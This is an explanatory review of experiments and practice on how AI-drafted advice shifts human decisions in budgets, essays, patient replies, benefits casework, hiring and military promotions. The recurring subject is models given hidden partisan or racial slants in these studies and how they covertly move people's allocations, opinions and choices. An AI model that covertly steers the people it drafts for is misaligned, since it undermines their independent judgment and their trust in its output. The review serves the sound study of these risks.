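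The dates seem to have helped only when managers had assigned the cases. They raised timely completion by about 5 points for those cases and by less than 1 point for cases the program had assigned, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Some of the gain may have come from analysts taking dated cases first and putting off undated ones. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no clear effect on fines or appeals. The experiment is therefore evidence that a suggested date can change when working officials finish a case, but there is little sign that it changes what they decide.

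The program probably did poorly because it lacked what managers knew about their staff. When managers assigned the work, a case on an experienced analyst's list was about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than one on a less experienced analyst's list. Under the program, the difference was 3 points. Nearly all of the program's loss was in complex cases. The program balanced workloads using data on the cases and analysts' capacity, but it had no information on who wrote well or worked reliably under pressure. It could not have had this information for 34 of the analysts, whom the agency had not yet hired when it ran the program.

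The comparison may make the managers look somewhat better than they normally would, because they had fewer analysts than usual to assign work to and could give each one more thought. The agency also had a large backlog and many temporary staff at the time. Ferreira and Cermeño León did not test letting managers change the program's lists, which would have been closer to how an official reviews an AI draft.

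## Experiments on budgets and written drafts

The program in Peru suggested dates without giving reasons. An AI-drafted budget usually comes with reasons, and the official can ask the model for more. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, came closest to testing this situation. They asked 299 Americans to divide a city's money and then discuss the division with a chatbot, which had a hidden political slant for nearly two thirds of them.

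### A mayor's budget and a partisan adviser

Participants each played a mayor dividing leftover funds among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They entered a first allocation in percentages and submitted it for comment to the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. They then had to send the chatbot at least three messages before entering a final allocation.

Half the participants were Democrats and half were Republicans. The researchers randomly gave each participant a conservative, liberal or neutral version of the same model. Hidden instructions told the conservative version to respond as a "radical right US Republican" who wanted more money for public safety and veterans, and the liberal version to respond as a radical left Democrat who wanted more for education and welfare. All three versions had to keep their answers short and avoid exact numbers, and the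 two partisan ones also had to avoid words that would reveal their politics.

People moved their allocations toward the model's side even when that side wasn't their own. The table gives the average change from the first to the final allocation in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Service | Democrats, conservative model | Republicans, liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
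| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

In both groups, about 8.4% of the money moved from the services the model disfavored to the ones it favored. In the earlier example of a $50 million fund, that would be $4.2 million.

Some of this movement may have come simply from reconsidering the budget, so the comparison with the neutral version matters more. Participants' changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group in all eight comparisons where the partisan model shared their politics, but in only four of the eight where it didn't. For example, Democrats with the conservative model added three points to public safety, which was not significantly different from the change among Democrats with the neutral model. The neutral version probably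 moved people too, perhaps toward a more even split. If so, the table overstates how much of the change came from the slant. The largest cuts, to education by Democrats and to public safety by Republicans, differed significantly from the changes in the neutral groups.

The partisan versions seem to have influenced participants mainly through framing. Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the conversations and found no significant difference between the three versions in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority. But the conservative version emphasized safe citizens and veterans who had sacrificed for their country, while the liberal one emphasized a more equitable society. Many participants (48%) invited the influence by asking the model for its opinion on the allocation.

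Noticing the slant did not seem to reduce its effect. About 54% of the people who used a partisan version said afterward that the model was probably or definitely biased, and their budgets shifted about as much as everyone else's. Fisher and colleagues warn that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference. They also could not randomly assign people to notice the slant, and some may have noticed it because the model had pushed them hard.

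The 5.7-point figure is not a forecast of the effect in a finance department. The participants were members of the public recruited online, who would not have to justify cuts to the people affected, such as school principals. The model was an old one instructed to be radical, which gave it a much stronger slant than researchers have measured in ordinary models without such instructions.

Other features of the experiment may have made the effect smaller than it would be in an office. Participants had already settled on an allocation when the model commented, so the experiment does not show what happens when an official sees the draft first, as is normal with a drafted budget. The model also gave no figures, so it could not act as a numerical anchor, as the many figures in a drafted budget could. Without figures from the model, it is also impossible to calculate a weight of advice.

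In a second task in the same experiment, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure policies, then gave their opinions. On policies that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing, even the neutral version moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, which shows how hard it is to find a neutral baseline. An office that tells its drafting tool to be neutral can't assume that the drafts will leave its staff's opinions unchanged.

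### Writing with a slanted autocomplete

The mayors knew they were getting advice, but an analyst typing a budget justification in a word processor may get suggestions, a sentence at a time, without asking for any. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, in which Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues tested the effect of such suggestions on 2,582 people.

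In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some saw suggestions of about 24 words from a model that the researchers had set to favor the tests, and could accept them by pressing tab. Others read a list of the model's arguments before writing, and a control group wrote unaided. Afterward, the views of people with autocomplete were almost half a point closer on a five-point scale to the model's position than those of the control group. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift.

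The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted none of the suggested words. This group was self-selected, but people who refuse suggestions are presumably more likely to disagree with them, so it is more surprising that they moved closer to the views in the suggestions. If the same thing happens in offices, a record of how much AI text each memo contains will miss part of the influence.

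In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with slanted AI suggestions shifted toward the position the suggestions favored, while the control group's did not shift. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterward, but neither reduced the shift. This is better evidence than the result from the mayors, because here the researchers decided who would know about the slant. Across the two experiments, about three quarters of the people with AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced," according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

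Some of the same researchers had found a similar effect three years earlier. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Of those who wrote with a model that favored social media, 45% later said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided.

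The posts shifted more than the writers' own opinions did, by about 0.5 standard deviations compared with about 0.2. People were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the model's side in a given sentence, although they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. In an organization, a director reads an analyst's memo but usually never learns what the analyst privately thinks, so the memo could pass on a slant that the analyst only partly shares.

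People who finished their posts in under 160 seconds leaned further toward the model's view than those who took four to six minutes (0.38 against 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1). Participants chose their own pace, so haste may not be the cause. Still, staff who use a drafting tool to save time may resemble the fast writers more than the slow ones.

When a participant argued firmly against the model's assigned position, the model's suggestions tended to shift toward the participant's view, so Jakesch and colleagues inserted a hidden reminder before the participant's latest sentence. A model with a mild bias gets no such reminder, so an analyst with firm opinions might well pull its suggestions toward those opinions. The model would then have the most influence on analysts who hadn't made up their minds.

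Nobody knows exactly why writing with suggestions changes opinions, or how long the change lasts. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find that one side's arguments come to mind more easily. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI system for help, so he knows the idea started with him.

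### Doctors who edit drafts

Unlike the essay writers and mayors, doctors are professionally responsible for the result. They are also the best-studied professionals who edit AI drafts and send them under their own names. More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A doctor can send the draft as it is, edit it or write a new reply, much like an official with a drafted memo.

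Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to 18 invented patient messages, four of which had drafts with serious errors. Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent these drafts unedited, and at least 65% missed each error. On average the doctors missed about two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*.

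Together, these percentages show that for each flawed draft, at least four of the 20 doctors made changes but left the error in. An office that treats edits as proof of human review would have counted those drafts as reviewed.

One of the errors was an omission. A child's message showed typical signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, but the draft offered general advice about stomach viruses, which read like a sensible reply to a common complaint. Only five of the 20 doctors caught the omission.

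No real patient was waiting for an answer in the experiment. It also had no group of doctors who wrote replies unaided, so it can't show whether the drafts led to more errors than doctors would have made on their own. The doctors' trust in the drafts was a poor guide to their quality. In the survey afterward, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI system's performance.

In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, six radiation oncologists answered questions from invented cancer patients, first on their own and then by editing GPT-4's drafts. Mass General Brigham, the US hospital group where most of the researchers worked, reports that the edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the doctors' own answers. This corresponds roughly to a weight of advice above one half, though similarity between texts is a much rougher measure than distance between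 numbers. The doctors often kept the model's educational material, perhaps because they thought it was useful. But about 7% of the unedited drafts could have put a patient at risk, most often by failing to tell the patient to get urgent care.

In daily practice, clinicians seem far less willing to use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), by Soumik Mandal and colleagues, analyzed ten months of records from 75 professionals at a large New York health system, covering more than 55,000 patient messages. These professionals started from the draft 19.4% of the time when one was available. Using a draft cut the median response time from 355 to 331 seconds, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, but reading and rejecting other drafts often offset the time saved.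 The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Biro and colleagues told doctors to review the drafts and counted the errors that got through. The New York figure is how often clinicians chose to use a draft when they were free to ignore it. Use also varies between hospitals. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians in a hospital that works in a language other than English used the draft as a template in 58% of cases. Those who kept more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its wording.

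Clinicians may thus be quick to reject a draft but change little once they accept it. If officials behave the same way, the share of memos that start from an AI draft will be a poor measure of how closely anyone read those memos. Even if the share is low, AI drafts may have influenced the other memos, since officials, like clinicians, may read a draft before starting from scratch. However, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials nearly always needed to edit drafts before sending them. The 35% to 45% who sent flawed drafts unchanged may therefore be higher than the share in real practice.

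### Caseworkers who get right and wrong answers

Biro and colleagues' experiment lacked an unaided group, but a later experiment in social services had one. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food benefits. The caseworkers answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question.

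The researchers had prepared the chatbot's suggestions in advance and decided how many would be wrong. One caseworker might get a chatbot that was right 53% of the time, and another might get one that was always right. Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly without a chatbot, 57% with one that was right 53% to 73% of the time, and 76% with one that was right at least 96% of the time.

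To separate the effects of good and bad suggestions, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions that had appeared with an incorrect suggestion for at least some caseworkers. Unaided caseworkers got 38% of these right. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and an incorrect one lowered it to 18.5%. If a chatbot is right on a share *a* of such questions, the expected result is

73% × *a* + 18.5% × (1 − *a*)

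This equals the unaided 38% when *a* is about 0.36. A chatbot that was wrong more often than right could still improve the answers, because most of these questions were hard and the caseworkers did badly on their own.

On easy questions, by contrast, unaided caseworkers got about 75% right. A correct suggestion raised this to only 85%, and an incorrect one cut it by about two thirds. By the same calculation, a chatbot would have to be right roughly 80% of the time before it did more good than harm, though this figure is very rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy. Staff already do routine work well, so they have less to gain from a correct suggestion and more to lose from a wrong one, yet offices often start by using AI for this work because it seems safe.

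Caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its real accuracy (0.04), and they reported following about 70% of its suggestions. Their agreement with the chatbot did not depend significantly on its quality, although by the formula in the previous section people should give less weight to worse advice. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

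Caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice, as Collins would expect. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues consider ignoring good advice the bigger problem as chatbots improve, and it is for questions with a correct answer. In a budget, though, some reluctance to follow the draft may protect the official from its slant.

The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use other tools, so they couldn't look up a rule as they might at work. A difficult check of whether caseworkers were reading the instructions was failed by 37% of them, but the results were similar when these caseworkers were excluded. The suggestions did not save time. Caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with a suggestion and 38 without one.

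### A trial with project proposals

Scoring funding applications is much closer to budgeting. *Do AI-Generated Assessments Affect Social Impact Scoring by Human Evaluators?* (Banal-Estañol, 2025) is the registry entry for a trial designed to measure how an AI assessment changes such scores. The entry, last updated in January 2026, lists no results. Apolitical's *The Neotec shadow experiment* describes a test at Spain's innovation agency, run alongside its normal review of start-up grants. This is probably the same trial.

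Under the plan, assessors score a proposal's expected social impact from 1 to 10, read an AI-written assessment of the same proposal and may then change their score. Some AI assessments give only evidence from the proposal in a neutral tone, while others present the same evidence in language meant to persuade. For a small subset of proposals, assessors learn that there is no AI assessment but can still revise their score, which shows how much people change their minds without advice. The plan covers about 800 reviews by 149 assessors, who include outside experts, the agency's own technical assessors and volunteers from its staff.

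Comparing neutral and persuasive text would isolate the effect of wording. The mayors' experiment could not do this because its partisan chatbots differed in both their aims and their arguments. The researchers also have data on what became of some funded projects, so they can check whether assessors who followed the AI system made better predictions. This would help separate learning from anchoring. However, most assessors will have given their own score first, so this trial also won't show the effect of a draft that arrives before any human judgment.

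So far, the only account is an informal one from another funder. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a funding round in which staff first ran their usual process and then showed AI reports to the main decision makers before the final shortlist. The reports informed decisions on marginal proposals and included points that reviewers had not raised. The round had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of these decisions would have been different without the reports.

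### How far the designs apply to a budget office

| Experiment | Who took part | When they saw the AI text | What it can show about a budget office |
|---|---|---|---|
| City budget | Members of the public | After a first allocation | Slanted advice without figures can move money between services |
| Essays with autocomplete | Members of the public | While writing | Suggestions can change an author's text and opinion, and a warning may not help |
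| Simulated patient messages | Primary care doctors | Before writing anything | Professionals can edit a draft and still miss its errors |
| Real patient messages | Clinicians at work | Before or instead of writing | Staff may ignore most drafts when they are free to |
| Food-benefit questions | Caseworkers | Together with the question | Suggestions help or harm depending on their accuracy and on what staff already know |
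| Project proposals (no results listed) | Grant assessors | Mostly after a first score | Whether persuasive wording adds to the effect of the evidence |

The experiments with the clearest evidence of slant used members of the public, while those with professionals mostly tested how they handled errors. A careful reviewer can catch an error by checking it against the correct answer, but there is no correct answer to check when a draft gives education 24% of the budget instead of 26%. The results for doctors and caseworkers may therefore understate how easily a slant gets past an expert. They may instead overstate it, because a finance official often knows the departments well and will hear from any that lose money.

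Outside the experiments on hiring, none of this research gave a complete, mildly slanted draft to the officials who normally make the decision. Fisher and colleagues' task could easily be adapted to do this. Finance staff would play the mayor, and each would receive one of two drafts with different shares for education before entering any figures. Comparing the two groups' final allocations would give the anchoring index for a budget draft, which nobody has measured.

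## Experiments and practice in hiring and promotion

Research on hiring has come closer than research on budgets to measuring how a slanted draft affects a decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés with a simulated AI system whose racial bias the researchers controlled.

### Three candidates out of five, in four minutes

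In each task, participants read a job description and five résumés, all from men, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for an interview. Names and memberships in student and heritage groups indicated that two candidates were White and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. A separate group of raters had judged these four candidates' work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so anyone who picked him was probably not paying attention. Because many people associate race with status, the study used 16 jobs, half of them well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

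Two of the four qualified candidates came from each group, so anyone who chose three of them ended up with a majority from one group. Wilson and colleagues counted how often that majority was White. Participants did the first task without AI and then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. To set the moderate level, the researchers ran résumés through three open language models and copied the rates at which those models favored White candidates, reversing the rates for some participants. In the severe version, the system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

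The table gives the share of cases in which White candidates came out ahead, in the system's recommendations and in people's choices.

| Recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias toward White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
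| Severe bias toward White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People chose both groups at about the same rate when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the system's. People resisted severe bias a little, but still went along with it in 85% to 91% of cases.

The 90% figure can mislead because a White majority meant only one more White candidate than usual. Without AI, each of the four qualified candidates had about a 75% chance of an interview. When the AI was severely biased toward White candidates for well-paid jobs, their chance rose to about 95%, while non-White candidates with equally good résumés had about a 55% chance, which is still a large disadvantage.

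Participants in this experiment lost nothing by following the system, because they had to reject one of four equally good candidates and a recommendation was a convenient way to break the tie. Nothing in the résumés contradicted it, so this is not a clean case of automation bias. The experiment measures how a slanted recommendation affects close decisions, but not how much better a candidate has to be to overcome the slant. Close decisions are presumably common in hiring, though, and the text that Tang and colleagues planted also had most of its effect among near-equal finalists.

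The participants were also online workers rather than recruiters. Most had moderate hiring experience at best, though experience made no detectable difference to their choices. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of the tasks, which suggests that a fair number were rushing. The researchers dropped those tasks, along with others in which the system had recommended candidates at the wrong rates, and analyzed the remaining 1,526.

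Participants who had a low opinion of the system were still influenced by it. When choosing candidates for well-paid jobs, those who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority if the system was severely biased against White candidates. This analysis was exploratory, but its result agrees with the budget experiment, in which people who noticed the chatbot's slant shifted their budget allocations about as much as everyone else.

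Some participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés. The test measures how quickly a person pairs, for example, White faces with words for high status, and some employers use it in bias training. People who took it first chose about 13% more Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs and about 13% fewer Asian candidates for low-paid jobs, both contrary to stereotype. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no individual comparison was, so each 13% difference is a trend at most. There was no sign that the test made people follow the AI system less. The test seems to have changed which candidates they preferred for which jobs, whatever the system recommended.

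### Following the machine or following a stereotype

Wilson and colleagues did not give anyone the same recommendations from a human adviser, so their experiment can't show whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made that comparison in *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, which reports three experiments about evaluating teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, together with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers found no automation bias in any of the three.

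In their second experiment, with 904 people, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this *selective adherence*, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype they hold.

Selective adherence, unlike automation bias, depends on whom the advice is about. In this experiment it was about as strong with a human expert's advice as with an algorithm's. It can produce discrimination even when the model has no bias. Suppose a tool wrongly predicts poor performance for 50 minority teachers and 50 others, and officials correct 20 of the mistakes about minority teachers and 40 of the rest. They have overruled the tool in 60% of these cases, which looks like careful review, but 30 minority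 teachers and 10 others keep an undeserved bad rating.

The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It ran shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The scandal may have made the civil servants more alert, or they may differ from the earlier participants. If the scandal explains the result, selective adherence could return as memories of the scandal fade.

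Wilson and colleagues' figures don't show selective adherence either. If people adhered selectively, recommendations that matched a stereotype would move them most. In well-paid jobs, severe bias toward White candidates raised the share of White majorities by 41 points, and severe bias against them lowered it by 40. In low-paid jobs, recommendations that went against the stereotype moved people more (43 points versus 28). Participants' own associations between race and status did not help predict their choices. One possible reason is that the teacher experiments gave people contradictory evidence to weigh, so a stereotype could sway their decisions, while the résumés gave them almost no evidence either way.

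### Managers who check an "AI employee"

Some firms now describe AI systems as employees, with a job title and a place on the organization chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether this changes how carefully managers check drafts. The participants were managers in human resources (HR) or finance at private firms. HR managers checked job descriptions and finance managers checked budget documents, which are the kinds of documents they review at work. Each manager had 20 minutes to check as many as they could of five documents with deliberate errors.

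The researchers gave every group the same drafts, but told one group that an AI tool had produced them, another that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had written them, and a third that a human employee named Alex had. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026) describes a registered trial with the same design and ethics approval number. It is the same study, so the two records count as one piece of evidence.

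Wiles and colleagues scored each manager from 0 to 1, combining the share of errors the manager found with the share of flagged passages that were errors. Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work averaged 0.48. Across all 813 managers, how the work was labelled made no significant difference to the scores. This fits Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's results, since managers checked a machine's work about as well as a colleague's.

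The label did matter to managers whose firms list AI agents on their organization charts. In the initial survey of 1,261 managers, 23% said their firm does so. Among these managers, calling the documents' author an AI employee instead of an AI tool lowered the error-detection score by 0.07 from an average of 0.44, a drop of about 16%. With the employee label, they also asked for another review more often, by 22 percentage points from a base of 50%, although an unnecessary request cost them money. They assigned about nine points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and eight points more to the AI system.

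These managers did less checking themselves and passed more of it on to others. In a real office, the next reviewer might do the same, particularly if a manager has already approved the file.

The finding is suggestive but not firm. If the 23% also holds for the final sample, the group had about 190 managers, or some 60 per label. Firms that put AI on the chart also tend to be larger and are more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues found that firm size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern, but they could not randomly assign which firms put AI on their charts. They also tested only errors and did not examine slant.

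### Appraisals that start as AI drafts

Banks already use AI drafts for a task similar to the one these managers did. Citi's tool gathers information about an employee from the bank's systems and writes the first draft of the manager's appraisal, according to HR Dive. Employees with access to the bank's AI tools can also use them to draft self-evaluations, so the appraisal draft may be based partly on AI-written text. Patricia Gould, Citi's head of total rewards, said managers remain fully responsible for the final text.

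Employees can refuse to have AI used in their appraisal, and fewer than 1% had done so. Gould took this as a sign of comfort, but the rate would probably be low whether or not people liked the tool, because AI drafting is the default and an employee may not want to object to how a manager works just before that manager writes the appraisal.

JPMorgan lets staff draft evaluations with a chatbot but leaves pay and bonuses to managers' discretion, Raconteur reports. The draft could still affect pay, because a manager who has just signed a lukewarm review may find it hard to justify a large bonus. Many managers use AI for reviews whether or not their employer allows it, according to Carrier Management (2025).

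It is unclear how many managers use AI to assess or promote employees. In Resume Builder's *Half of managers use AI to determine who gets promoted and fired*, 91% of managers who use AI to manage their teams said they use it to assess performance, and 77% said they use it to determine promotions. This is a commercial poll, and the percentages exclude managers who don't use AI to manage people, so the results show that the practice exists but are weak evidence of how common it is.

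AI drafting can make an appraisal less informative by improving its prose. *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse* (Dellarocas, 2026) argues that AI drafts give every appraisal the same fluent, confident tone. A promotion committee could once guess from a vague, generic page that the manager hadn't paid much attention to the employee. If a model turns the same thin notes into a persuasive page, the committee loses that clue, even though the manager's judgment is still just as weak.

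Dellarocas would instead have AI find evidence, such as a memo in which an employee corrected a flawed assumption, and link to it so that the manager can check it. He would also let employees choose which examples go into the appraisal. This should make invented or exaggerated praise easier to catch, but the model would still influence the appraisal because it selects the memos. In Betley and colleagues' Job Offer task, much of the slant was in this kind of selection.

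The manager's phrasing can also change the draft. *It's How You Ask* (2026) took real workplace prompts and added features more common in women's language, such as "I think," "maybe" and "isn't it?" The researchers measured changes in the length, complexity, formality and style of the answers, and found that these features influenced the models more than explicit markers such as names did. Two managers with the same opinion of an employee might therefore get different drafts because one writes more tentatively, even if names are removed from the prompt.

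Models may also describe men and women differently. *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which AI-written reference letters for women were less likely to emphasize leadership. The models in that experiment are now old, so an office would need to test its current tool before drawing conclusions. An employee would have trouble noticing any of this. According to *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, people usually see only the final feedback, not how much of it a model wrote.

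### How the wording of a file excluded officers

An appraisal can affect a career long after the conversation about it, because other people and systems read the file. The US Army has used an algorithm for several years to decide which officers to invite to the boards that select commanders. DefenseScoop reported in 2023 that the algorithm took less than 18 hours to do a job that took staff up to eight weeks.

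One year the algorithm left out military intelligence officers. Maj. Gen. Hope Rampy, who heads the Army's Human Resources Command, attributed this to the wording of evaluation reports in certain branches, according to Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process*. Staff had to invite more than 30 officers the algorithm had missed. Retraining has since reduced such mistakes to fewer than five a year, MeriTalk reports.

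That looks like a clear improvement, but both numbers count only the mistakes that staff noticed. It is easy to notice that a whole branch is missing from a list, but much harder to notice 30 missing officers from 30 different units. MeriTalk reports that a team reviews each step of the system's recommendations. But to estimate how many suitable officers the system still misses, people would have to read a random sample of the files it excluded, without knowing the system's decision.

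In the fall of 2025 the Army announced a pilot of a similar screen for the promotion of noncommissioned officers, such as sergeants. Their promotion boards must score thousands of records, including those of soldiers with no real chance. Officials said the screen would check prerequisites, such as whether a soldier has attended the required school, and remove people who are "not really competitive." School attendance can be checked in a record, but the board exists to judge who is competitive. Task & Purpose reports that the Army's algorithm also scores evaluation reports automatically, which goes well beyond checking prerequisites.

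The Army says its controls keep the system from considering soldiers' names, ranks or branches. The case of the intelligence officers shows why such controls may not be enough, since an algorithm that never sees an officer's branch can still give lower scores to the phrases that branch uses. If AI tools start writing the evaluation reports, soldiers could also get lower scores because their commanders use a different drafting tool, or none.

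The Air Force is also experimenting with AI in officer promotions. David Wolfe, its senior enlisted leader, said in May 2026 that the service is "not letting AI pick" officers but is automating background work so that the material is "easy to see" for the people who decide. Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026) does not describe what the system prepares. If the system condenses a 20-year career into a page, it may have more influence than Wolfe's description implies. A score on that page could also change what the board pays attention to. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites laboratory work by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk scores changed how heavily people weighed risk against other considerations, even when their predictions became more accurate.

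A screen can do more harm to a candidate than a biased rating. Even under the most severe bias in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, an equally qualified candidate from the disfavored group kept about a 55% chance of an interview, because participants could still read his résumé. A soldier whose file never reaches the board has no chance unless somebody goes looking for it. (In private hiring, someone whom a widely used vendor's screen rejects may meet the same rejection at one employer after another.)

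### Who sits on the panel

An AI system can influence promotions by choosing the reviewers, even if it reads nothing about the candidates. In June 2025 the US State Department planned to use its in-house chatbot, StateChat, to choose the members of its Foreign Service Selection Boards, which review diplomats for promotion. Satter and Pamuk of Reuters, who saw an internal cable about the plan, reported that StateChat would select members by skill code and grade. The department would then screen the list for problems such as disciplinary cases. A spokesperson said the evaluations themselves "will not be done by AI."

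In May, before the plan, the department had abruptly postponed the boards and told members it had already chosen that it no longer needed them, according to AFSA (2025), the diplomats' union. In its cable, the department promised "unbiased selection" but did not mention the legal requirement that women and minorities be well represented on the boards. Months earlier, GAO's *Foreign Service Promotions* (2024) had found too few members of historically disadvantaged ethnic groups and too few people with disabilities on the boards, as well as gaps in how the department documented its process. No public account appears to confirm whether StateChat chose any members.

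The spokesperson's assurance covers the ratings, but the choice of raters can matter just as much. Suppose 40% of the eligible officers value experience in managing an embassy above knowledge of a region, and the other 60% the reverse. A board of five, drawn at random from a large pool of these officers, has about a 32% chance of a majority that puts management first. If the selection rule favors skill codes common among managers, and 60% of the resulting pool puts management first, the chance rises to 68%. Candidates with management experience would then do much better, even though no AI system had rated anyone and every board member had voted honestly.

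It is also unclear why this task needs a chatbot. A short program can draw names at random from a list of eligible officers with the right codes and grades, and anyone can repeat the draw later to check it. StateChat may run such a program when asked. But if its language model picks the names, the result may be no more random than GPT-5.5's picks of leisure activities were. An outside reviewer would need the department's instructions to StateChat, the list of officers it chose from, and the names it returned to find out which method it used.

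## How small shifts add up across offices and years

In the example of the $50 million fund, an AI draft costs education $1.2 million in one year, which a school system could probably absorb. But next year's budget usually starts from this year's, so a new draft with the same slant can reduce an amount that was already reduced. Many offices also use the same few models, so one slant can affect all their budgets at the same time.

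### When last year's budget is the starting point

The official in the example wanted to give education 30% and moved 40% of the way to a draft that gave it 24%, which left 27.6%. Suppose the official treats 27.6% as the normal share the next year, and the new draft again gives education 24%. Moving 40% of the way leaves 26.2%, and a year later 25.3%. After *n* years, education's share in percent is

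24 + 6 × 0.6^*n*

which is within half a point of 24% after five years. The weight of advice affects only the speed. An official who moves just 10% of the way each year also ends up near 24%, but needs more than six years to cover half the distance.

Officials may remember what they originally wanted, though. Suppose the official starts each year by recovering half the gap between last year's share and 30%, and only then reads the draft. If last year's share was *x*, the new share is

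0.6 × (*x* + 30)/2 + 0.4 × 24 = 0.3*x* + 18.6

Education's share settles at about 26.6%, which means it loses $1.7 million a year instead of the $3 million it would lose at 24%. If an official recovered the whole gap every year, the loss would stay at $1.2 million. The long-run loss therefore depends heavily on how far officials move the budget back toward their own view each year, which nobody seems to have measured.

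### Where the calculation breaks down

The share proposed in the draft may fall below 24% in later years. A model that receives last year's budget in its prompt might start from that year's share, and if it always proposed 20% less, the share could keep shrinking toward zero.

| Year | Draft stays at 24%, no recovery | Draft stays at 24%, half the gap recovered | Draft is 20% below last year's share, no recovery |
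|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.6% | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| 2 | 26.2% | 26.9% | 25.4% |
| 3 | 25.3% | 26.7% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 24.5% | 26.6% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 24.0% | 26.6% | 13.0% |

Training can create a similar loop. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* describes how a system's outputs can shape who receives health services, and how the records of those services then become training data for the next version. South Korea's budget review model could have the same problem if later versions are trained on reviews it helped write. But offices often replace their models, and a new model may have a different slant.

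The official's own 30% may also change. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether arrays of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI system that leaned toward "sad," and could then change theirs. Their initial answers also shifted, from calling 50.7% of the arrays sad in the first block of trials with the system to 61.4% in the last, although the correct share was half.

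In the three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after they stopped using it. If officials' own views move toward recent budgets in the same way, the figure will eventually fall from 26.6% to 24%.

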